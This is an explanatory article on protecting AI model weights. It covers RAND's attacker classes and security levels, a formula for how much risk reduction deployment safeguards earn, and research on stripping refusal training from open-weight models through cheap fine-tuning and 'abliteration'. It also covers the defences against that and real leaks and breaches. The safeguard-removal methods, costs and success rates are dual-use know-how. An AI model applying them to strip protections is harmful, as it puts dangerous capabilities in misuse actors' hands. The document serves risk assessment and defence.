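# Model weight security and the credit given to deployment safeguards

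## Model weights, deployment safeguards and the five security levels

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer produces them by running very large amounts of text and other data through a training process, which gradually adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model. Ordinary users don't have access to the weights. They type into a website or an app, and the developer's servers run the model and send back only the answer.

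Several developers have written policies for when a model becomes able to help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December. The usual plan is to release such a model with deployment safeguards, measures to stop users from getting dangerous help: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, banning accounts, and vetting customers who get fuller access.

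Deployment safeguards work on people who reach the model through the developer's product. Someone who copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere escapes most of these safeguards. The case for releasing a dangerous model therefore depends partly on how well the developer protects the weights, and on whether it protects them from anyone a dangerous user could get them from.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

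*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, singles out the weights among an AI company's assets because they hold the result of its spending on data, algorithms and computing. The report cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing such a model from scratch has to repeat the work that went into it, but someone who steals the weights can skip that work and needs little else.

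A thief who has the weights also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). RAND converts this to $0.0065 a word, but by its own ratio of tokens to words, it must have meant a thousand words. This is a running cost, and someone still has to own or rent machines large enough to hold the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout that the weights fit into. It is much less information than the weights, more employees have to know it, and RAND thought a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

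*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), contrasts the theft of weights with the theft of research ideas. A stolen training method is worth little without the computing, data and engineers to carry it out, but the holder of a stolen weights file can use the model straight away and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own purposes.

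### Where each safeguard sits

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on dangerous requests and suitable refusals, which changes the same weights that hold its other abilities. A thief who copies the weights therefore also copies the refusal training. But the thief can then train the model further to comply with dangerous requests, and researchers have run experiments on how much training that takes.

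A classifier is a trained model, separate from the model it protects, that scores text for danger. When Anthropic announced the protections for Claude Opus 4, it described classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers run alongside Claude on Anthropic's side of the connection, so a copy of Claude on someone else's machine runs without them. An Anthropic safeguards plan lets some users reach models whose output the classifiers do not restrict, which shows that the model and the classifiers are separable.

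The remaining safeguards depend even more clearly on the developer's own systems. For monitoring, Anthropic's plan includes more powerful offline classifiers that search for attempts at jailbreaking (tricking a model past its safeguards), but the records they examine don't include a thief's prompts to a stolen model. Bans and vetted access work through accounts, which a thief doesn't need. Anthropic says it protects the weights because people who had them could use its models "without deployment protections".

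Deployment safeguards and weight security overlap a little. RAND's list of ways to steal a model includes extraction and distillation, in which an attacker sends many queries through the ordinary product and uses the answers to reconstruct the weights or train an imitation. Limits on queries to the product therefore also protect the model. But if an attacker copies the weight file itself, refusal training is the only deployment safeguard that remains.

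### Capability thresholds and safeguard credit

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or security. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies. It found that they include capability thresholds, security for the model weights, and mitigations for the deployed model.

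Anthropic's policy requires the company to apply a higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Claude Opus 4 met the second condition in May 2025, and Anthropic applied the stronger protections, called ASL-3, as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents ASL-3 as a pair of standards, a deployment standard to make catastrophic misuse harder and a security standard to protect the weights from theft.

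When a developer argues that a model above a threshold is safe to release, it claims safeguard credit: the reduction in estimated risk that it attributes to its safeguards. The claim concerns a misuse actor, the person or group the safeguards should stop, for example a novice seeking a biological weapon. A short formula shows how this credit depends on the weights:

risk = (1 − s) × j × H + s × H

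Here s is the chance that the misuse actor obtains the weights, j is the chance that the safeguards fail against someone using the product, and H is the harm if the dangerous capability is available. The left-hand term covers the case in which the misuse actor does not have the weights and has to get past the safeguards. The right-hand term covers the case in which the actor has the weights, and it does not include j because the safeguards no longer make a difference.

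Suppose s is 0.05, j is 0.02 and H is 1. The product route contributes 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and the theft route contributes 0.05, for a total risk of 0.069. Without safeguards (j = 1), the risk would be 1, so the safeguard credit is 1 − 0.069 = 0.931. In general, the credit is (1 − s) × (1 − j) × H.

| Case | s | j | Risk | Safeguard credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
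| Safeguards fail half as often | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0595 | 0.9405 |
| Misuse actor half as likely to get the weights | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.0445 | 0.9555 |
| Safeguards never fail | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Developer publishes the weights | 1 | any value | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured s or j for a real model in this way. Halving j lowers the risk from 0.069 to 0.0595, while halving s lowers it to 0.0445, because theft accounts for nearly three quarters of the initial risk. Even perfect safeguards leave a risk of 0.05. For other values too, halving the larger of s and j reduces the risk more. If s were only 0.001, the risk would be about 0.021, nearly all of it from the product, and better classifiers would be the obvious place to spend money.

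The bottom row of the table describes an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download. RAND leaves such models out of its scheme because there is no value in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can get. Their safeguard credit in the formula is zero.

The formula leaves out hardware and skill. A misuse actor who has the weights but cannot run them is no more dangerous than before. If only half of those who obtained the weights could use them, the effect would be the same as halving s, and the risk would again be 0.0445. A novice without money or technical help might well be unable to use them, but a well-funded group probably could.

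The formula also treats H as equal on both routes, but the harm from theft could be larger because a thief can retrain the model and try the same question a thousand times without anyone noticing. Theft may also add little harm if a model of similar ability is already available for download. Safeguards can also fail to different degrees. Anthropic says that ASL-3 aims to stop jailbreaks that reliably draw out long chains of weapons-related help, rather than single facts that anyone can look up.

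The comparison becomes worse for stolen weights over time. Anthropic expects people to find new jailbreaks and plans to repair the safeguards quickly when they do, for instance by generating similar attacks and training a new classifier on them. Such repairs can bring j back down, but a developer cannot recall a copied file, so a single theft while a model still matters permanently determines the outcome for that model.

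The variable s is the chance that the *misuse actor* obtains the weights, which differs from the chance that somebody steals them. A government might steal a model and keep it to itself, while another thief might leak, sell or give the weights to others (onward transfer). To estimate s, a developer needs to know who could take the weights.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should withstand. SL3, for instance, means security that should hold against OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions in full.

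| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Examples | Level that should hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; wholly untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack tools, no access | Many professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job | SL2 |
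| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | One hundred people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
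| OC5 | One thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The steps between classes are uneven. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5, but only tenfold from OC3 to OC4. OC3 and OC4 differ far more in the state resources available to the attacker. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful of operations.

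OC3 is unusual because it puts an insider, such as an employee with a grudge, in the same class as a criminal gang of ten. An insider here is an employee or contractor who misuses access, whether alone or for an outside party. RAND grouped the two because it judged that robust defence against either costs about the same. The defences overlap only in part, and RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes both sets. A company could therefore be strong against hackers but weak against insiders, and still describe itself as near SL3.

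RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations at SL2 and SL4. For SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by its class of attacker.

### The defences at each level

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 requires measures that a competent technology company already has: multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, a cloud provider's guarded data centres, and best-effort encryption of the weights. RAND thought these measures were reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

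SL2 is mostly the same kind of work done thoroughly. The weights stay on servers and off employees' laptops, a dedicated system manages the encryption keys, staff use physical security keys to log in for sensitive work, and outside testers try to break in. RAND does not require SL2 to withstand insiders, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL3 the company has to assume that an attacker already has some unexpected access. Its main response is to reduce the number of ways to reach the weights. Authorised staff work with the weights only through a software interface that makes copying hard, sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and the company runs a programme to detect insider threats. It also sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems meant to expose intruders. Two independent layers of security have to stand between an attacker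 and the weights, in case one fails.

At SL4, the defender no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The benchmark calls for four independent layers of security, isolated storage, and confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it. It also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit relies on the size of the weights, which RAND put in the terabytes for leading models. One terabyte takes about 28 hours to transfer at ten megabytes a second and nearly four months at a hundred kilobytes a second, which gives the defender far longer to notice. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful, while others thought it both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

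SL5 requires the weights, except for copies in production use, to be kept on a network with no outside connection. Nobody may enter the site unsupervised, specialists must formally verify key hardware components, and the model must take the same time to produce every answer so that attackers can't learn anything from the timing. The benchmark is eight independent security layers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Whether a company can reach SL4 or SL5 while selling access to its models remains disputed.

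Money spent on one defence does not make up for a gap in another. If a less secure copy of the weights exists, or a technician will take a bribe, encrypting the main copy does little to prevent theft.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion): six government security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. Nearly half worked at the companies to which the benchmarks would apply. They gave RAND practical knowledge that it could hardly have got elsewhere, but they also had an interest in what counts as a reasonable demand.

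After defining the attacker classes, RAND's team compiled nine categories of ways to get at the weights, 38 in all. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords through bribery and extortion to armed break-in and military takeover. The team included a method if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented considered the method new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public.

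The experts then rated how feasible each method was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, and counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them took further steps. RAND describes the published scores as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than strict averages.

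The scores determined the security level to which most defences were assigned. If an attack method scored above 1 for some class of attacker, the defences against it belong in the lowest level that has to withstand that class. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so the defences against them enter only at SL4 or SL5. The team then adjusted the assignments in several rounds with the experts, partly to add overlapping layers of defence that could not be identified by considering each method separately.

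The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed so much about the upper levels that SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's scores for states may also be too low, since several national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

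A security level also does not give a value for s. The feasibility scores each describe a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If twenty separate operations each had a one per cent chance of reaching the weights, the chance of at least one succeeding would be about 18 per cent. RAND uses the word "likely" to define a level but attaches no number to it, and it offers the benchmarks for calibration rather than as a standard that a company can formally comply with.

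### Later revisions of the scale

RAND revised the 2024 report once, in June of that year, to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and extend the appendix on methods of attack. The definitions have not changed since. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework in July 2026, they kept the five attacker classes and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", so SL3 in the 2024 report is the same level as WSL3 in the 2026 framework.

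Their new scale, ISL1 to ISL5, covers algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. Drawing on twenty experts, they list 44 ways to steal such insights, including through overheard conversations and former employees. A company may reasonably aim for different levels, such as WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The distinction also matters for safeguard credit, because an actor with stolen insights and enough computing power can train a new model without the original developer's safeguards. The formula above does not account for this possibility.

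Some of RAND's later work does not use the levels. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers general advice to developers and security staff. Its list of controls for protecting weights ranges from encryption and backups to badges and guards, but does not grade them by type of attacker.

Outside RAND, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force has started to turn the top level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a preliminary draft, keeps RAND's OC5 attacker, with its thousand people and budget of up to a billion dollars, and adds research, training inputs and model outputs to the list of things to protect. Its main scenario is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models are worth more in internal use than as a product. The expected thief is a rival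 state.

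## What happens to safeguards once the weights are out

Open-weight models are the closest available substitute for stolen weights. Anyone who downloads one can run, inspect and alter it in private, much as a thief could with a copy of a closed model. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

The match isn't exact, because the best closed models are more capable than the open ones and their developers may train them to refuse in other ways. But anyone who has a model's weights can do the same things with them, however they got them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. A defence is therefore best measured by how much time, money and skill an attacker needs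 to overcome it.

### Early experiments on Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta put a lot of work into training Llama 2-Chat to refuse harmful requests. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), was the most capable open-weight model at its release. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid its safety training for less than $200, using a single graphics processor (GPU). Their method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the cost down by training a small add-on to the original weights, which stay unchanged.

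The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95 per cent), while the altered model refused five of the same requests (0.6 per cent). The altered model did as well as the original on general tests. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It also complied with most requests in a separate set about copyright, which the fine-tuning did not cover, so the fine-tuning seems to have weakened refusal in general.

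A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in five minutes for under 50 cents, and from the 70-billion version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. Newer methods cut those times to one minute and 30 minutes. The paper estimates that equivalent work took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022. The process produces an add-on of less than 100 megabytes that anyone with a copy of the model can attach, so only one person needs the skill to make it.

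These models are now old, and Lermen and colleagues called the misuse risk from models of that time limited. Their experiments are evidence about how hard it is to remove refusals from the weights, but not about how much damage a model can do once its refusals are gone.

### Results on newer models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each. Five were versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

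That limit on lost ability matters because a damaged model can comply with every request and still be of little use. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 per cent to 18 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues score the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Even with the limit in place, the most damaging attack on each of the 21 models raised its score above 0.74. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special hardening reached 0.86 to 0.90. Some models already scored high before the attack. Mistral-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 0.64 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, so a customer can weaken a model's refusals by accident.

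Larger models did no better. In smaller trials, Hossain and colleagues took Qwen3-32B to 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that, after light fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 72 to 79 per cent of the time, and that a 14-billion-parameter version failed similarly.

An attacker can also get past safeguards without fine-tuning, by editing the weights to suppress an internal signal that accompanies refusals. This is called "abliteration". In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled on one benchmark from 7 to 97 per cent. They counted a request as fulfilled if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, which makes the attack look stronger. But on hardened versions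 of the model, ten variants chosen in advance still achieved on average 85 per cent of the full effect.

None of these models is near the current frontier. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on a benchmark run by Tech Against Terrorism, says that targeted removal has now been demonstrated on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model with about a trillion parameters, but warns that the process is uncertain at this scale and can degrade the model. In the benchmark, two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests for help with terrorism, while the 27 models together fully refused 57 per cent. The article says it is not publicly known whether the newest and largest releases, such as Kimi K3, resist the same treatment, and argues that a competent team could find out in a few weeks.

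### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach has a basic flaw, because a determined attacker won't use the released version. OpenAI would also have no meaningful way to intervene after release. Its researchers therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and evaluated that version.

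Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate the attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which rewards a model for answers that meet a chosen goal.

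The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with mild tuning the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist tasks, including laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

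OpenAI's test for release was whether the altered model reached "High" capability, which in biology means that a model can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High. For biology, they used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which does not refuse requests, to make the comparison fair.

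| Area | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Above the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats, below it on finding errors in protocols |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
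| Cybersecurity | Worse on every test | No model solved any of the simulated network attacks without hints |

Much of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing and from its use of a browser. Cybersecurity performance barely improved. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

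OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

The study has clear weaknesses. OpenAI was assessing its own product, used fairly small training sets, and gave the model only basic tools. It also did not train the model on the biological documents it had removed from the original training data, though a real attacker might. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same treatment, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added. They also caution against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases, each only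 slightly ahead of the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

In terms of the formula above, OpenAI set s to 1, giving the safeguards no credit, and argued that H was small enough. This argument works only for a model below the threshold. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released it behind safeguards. If someone stole that model's weights, OpenAI could not use the argument it made for gpt-oss.

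### Training a model to resist tampering

The main reply to these results is that developers could build stronger protection into the weights themselves. A method called TAR repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model keeps refusing afterwards. Another method, SEAM, tries to shape the weights so that a change that improves the model on harmful tasks makes it worse on ordinary ones, leaving the attacker with a broken model.

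Both defences assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues instead tried abliteration on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without the defences. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each version fulfilled on three benchmarks, before and after abliteration.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
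| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM barely helped. TAR looks better at 33 per cent, but Kuo and colleagues report 77 per cent elsewhere in the paper for what should be the same HarmBench test, so the lower figure is hard to rely on. Kuo and colleagues say the defences failed because they leave the harmful knowledge in place and guard only one way of getting at it. Their own defence, which includes abliteration in the training, lowered the success of these attacks by 10 to 20 per cent.

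TAR also sharply reduces a model's general performance. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, it cut the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12 but lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from 0.45 to about 0.18. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A company selling access to a model could hardly accept such a loss.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some helped against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. Once tuned, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the two defences tuned this way still left scores of 0.82 or more. Tamper resistance of this kind may prevent accidents by ordinary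 customers, but a thief has no reason to use a weak attack.

Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers introducing defences against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers tested them, the best defences withstood several hundred.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Abliteration cannot give a thief knowledge that the model never learned. This is the reason for filtering the pretraining data, the text from which a model acquires most of its knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data and others on filtered data. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats,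 which was about 8 per cent of the documents. A more selective filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check, and filtering of this kind added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

The researchers measured the effect with biology questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss in the models' general abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of biological text they had filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main rival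 defence.

Each 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars at ordinary rental prices. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this amount is not very large, and that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

The researchers think that the data could be harder to get than the computing power. They had an existing collection of biological papers, and its makers estimated that the collection and its test questions cost over $200,000. A real attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, and the material for a weapon could be even harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of this data an attacker would need. A government with its own biological research programme would presumably already have it.

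Filtering also does little to stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage about as well as an unfiltered one. They could block this by adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. This gap may be less serious than it looks, because a person who already has the right documents gets less from a model than one who doesn't. But a capable model could still help that person understand and apply them.

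The evidence from larger models is less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered the training data for gpt-oss, cutting several biological datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, since a model may be able to learn a subject from half of a large body of text. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole areas of science, depending on how the developer does it, but is less promising for general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

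It is also unclear how well the method scales. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as its stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after removing individual tokens as after using a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after training. Removing whole documents, which is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues did, raised the number of tokens needed to only 1.5 times that of the unlearning method. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover the knowledge, relative to the computing used for their original training.

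More recent work tries to go further than filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters out a subject and also actively suppresses it during pretraining. To restore medical knowledge to a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers unwanted knowledge into a particular set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. Restoring that knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering.

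All of these methods help after a theft only if the stolen model is the version without the dangerous knowledge. Some developers of biological models leave that knowledge out altogether. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for the genetic model Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms. But the same paper says one alternative to filtering has the advantage that it can produce two models, one for the public and one with the dangerous capability for trusted users. A company that did this would still have to guard the second model's weights.

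### Releasing weights in locked form

Some researchers have tried to publish weights in a form that people can run but cannot easily alter. TaylorMLP replaces some of the weights with the coefficients of a truncated Taylor series, a mathematical approximation. Users can compute the model's answers from these coefficients, but up to eight times more slowly, which discourages large-scale abuse. The original weights are supposed to stay hidden, which should make it hard for an attacker to fine-tune the model.

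Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, recovered the original weights from a single locked release. They had noticed that such schemes offered only informal reasons for thinking the locked form hard to reverse, and they set out definitions of the kind that cryptographers use. In the weakest, a scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of recovering the original weights. A stronger one requires that no attacker can get the model's answers more cheaply than by running the locked version. If recovery is cheap, the two are related as follows:

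chance of recovering the weights ≤ chance of running the model cheaply

An attacker who recovers the original weights can run them, so a scheme that fails the weakest definition, as TaylorMLP does, also fails the stronger one. Yang and colleagues add that even a scheme that met the weakest definition might be of little practical use, because many attacks don't need the exact original weights.

A better scheme would still do little against theft, because the developer has to produce the original weights before it can lock them, and an intruder on its servers would look for the originals. Some cryptographic methods keep the weights hidden even while a model is running, and they are provably secure under standard assumptions, but they are currently far too slow for large language models.

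### Who each protection would stop

Refusal training stops only people who can't remove it themselves or find a copy of the model from which someone else has removed it. The Combating Terrorism Center article reports that people have removed refusal training from large open models within days of release, and that the altered versions are available on the same public repositories as the originals. People could do the same to a closed model that leaked to the public, as Meta's first LLaMA did in 2023.

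A thief might not even have to remove the refusals, because some versions of a model don't have them. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, for example, used a helpful-only version of o3, which is kept for testing and complies with dangerous requests by design. A copy saved before safety training began would also lack trained refusals. Even a perfect method of making refusals permanent would not make these files safe if they were stolen.

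Filtering the training data would remain effective for longer, mainly against people who lack specialist documents or the expertise to choose them. This could be a real obstacle for a small group. The attacks researchers have tried do not show how long it would last, because they used about a day's computing on small models and a stronger attack might succeed sooner.

A model's size also offers protection, at least against a lone novice. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an individual to run at home, and a stolen frontier model might be just as hard to run. But if someone with enough hardware offered a copy without safeguards as an online service, the novice would need only an account to use it.

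## Known leaks, thefts and intrusions at AI companies

By the start of December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. But people had leaked less advanced models, stolen AI companies' trade secrets, used restricted models without permission, and trained rival models on the answers of American ones. The deployment safeguards that still affect the people behind an incident depend on what they obtained.

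| What they obtained | What they can do with it | Safeguards that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run and retrain the model in private | Refusal training, until they remove it |
| Secrets, such as designs or passwords | Build a model of their own, or prepare another intrusion | All of them on the original model, none on a new one |
| Use of the model | Send it prompts on someone else's servers | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans, but vetting has failed |
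| Capability copied through outputs | Train their own model on the answers | All of them while collecting answers, none in the new model unless its maker adds them |

### Leaked and stolen weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. That person was presumably an approved researcher or had got the files from one. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files had already spread too widely to recover.

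LLaMA had no refusal training, so Meta's checks on applicants were the main safeguard, and the leak made them pointless. The harm seems to have been small. The models weren't very capable by later standards, and in July 2023 Meta published their successor, Llama 2, for general download.

The French developer Mistral lost a model in a similar way in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 and distributed fairly openly. The leaked copy contained a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

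Neither leaker had to get past the defences described in RAND's security levels, because the companies had themselves shared the files. Weights can leak through a partner that holds a copy even if the developer guards its own servers well.

The clearest case of outsiders reaching weights came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company with more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the intruders affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, and Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data. "Incomplete" could mean half-trained models or only parts of the files. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the first of two breaches to a well-known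 criminal group that was after money.

Fireworks gives developers access to open-weight models, so the affected models were probably versions of files anyone could already download. If so, the intruders gained little dangerous ability. The incident still matters for weight security because the intruders were ordinary criminals rather than a state.

### Stolen secrets

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times, which reported the intrusion in July 2024, said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The company's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

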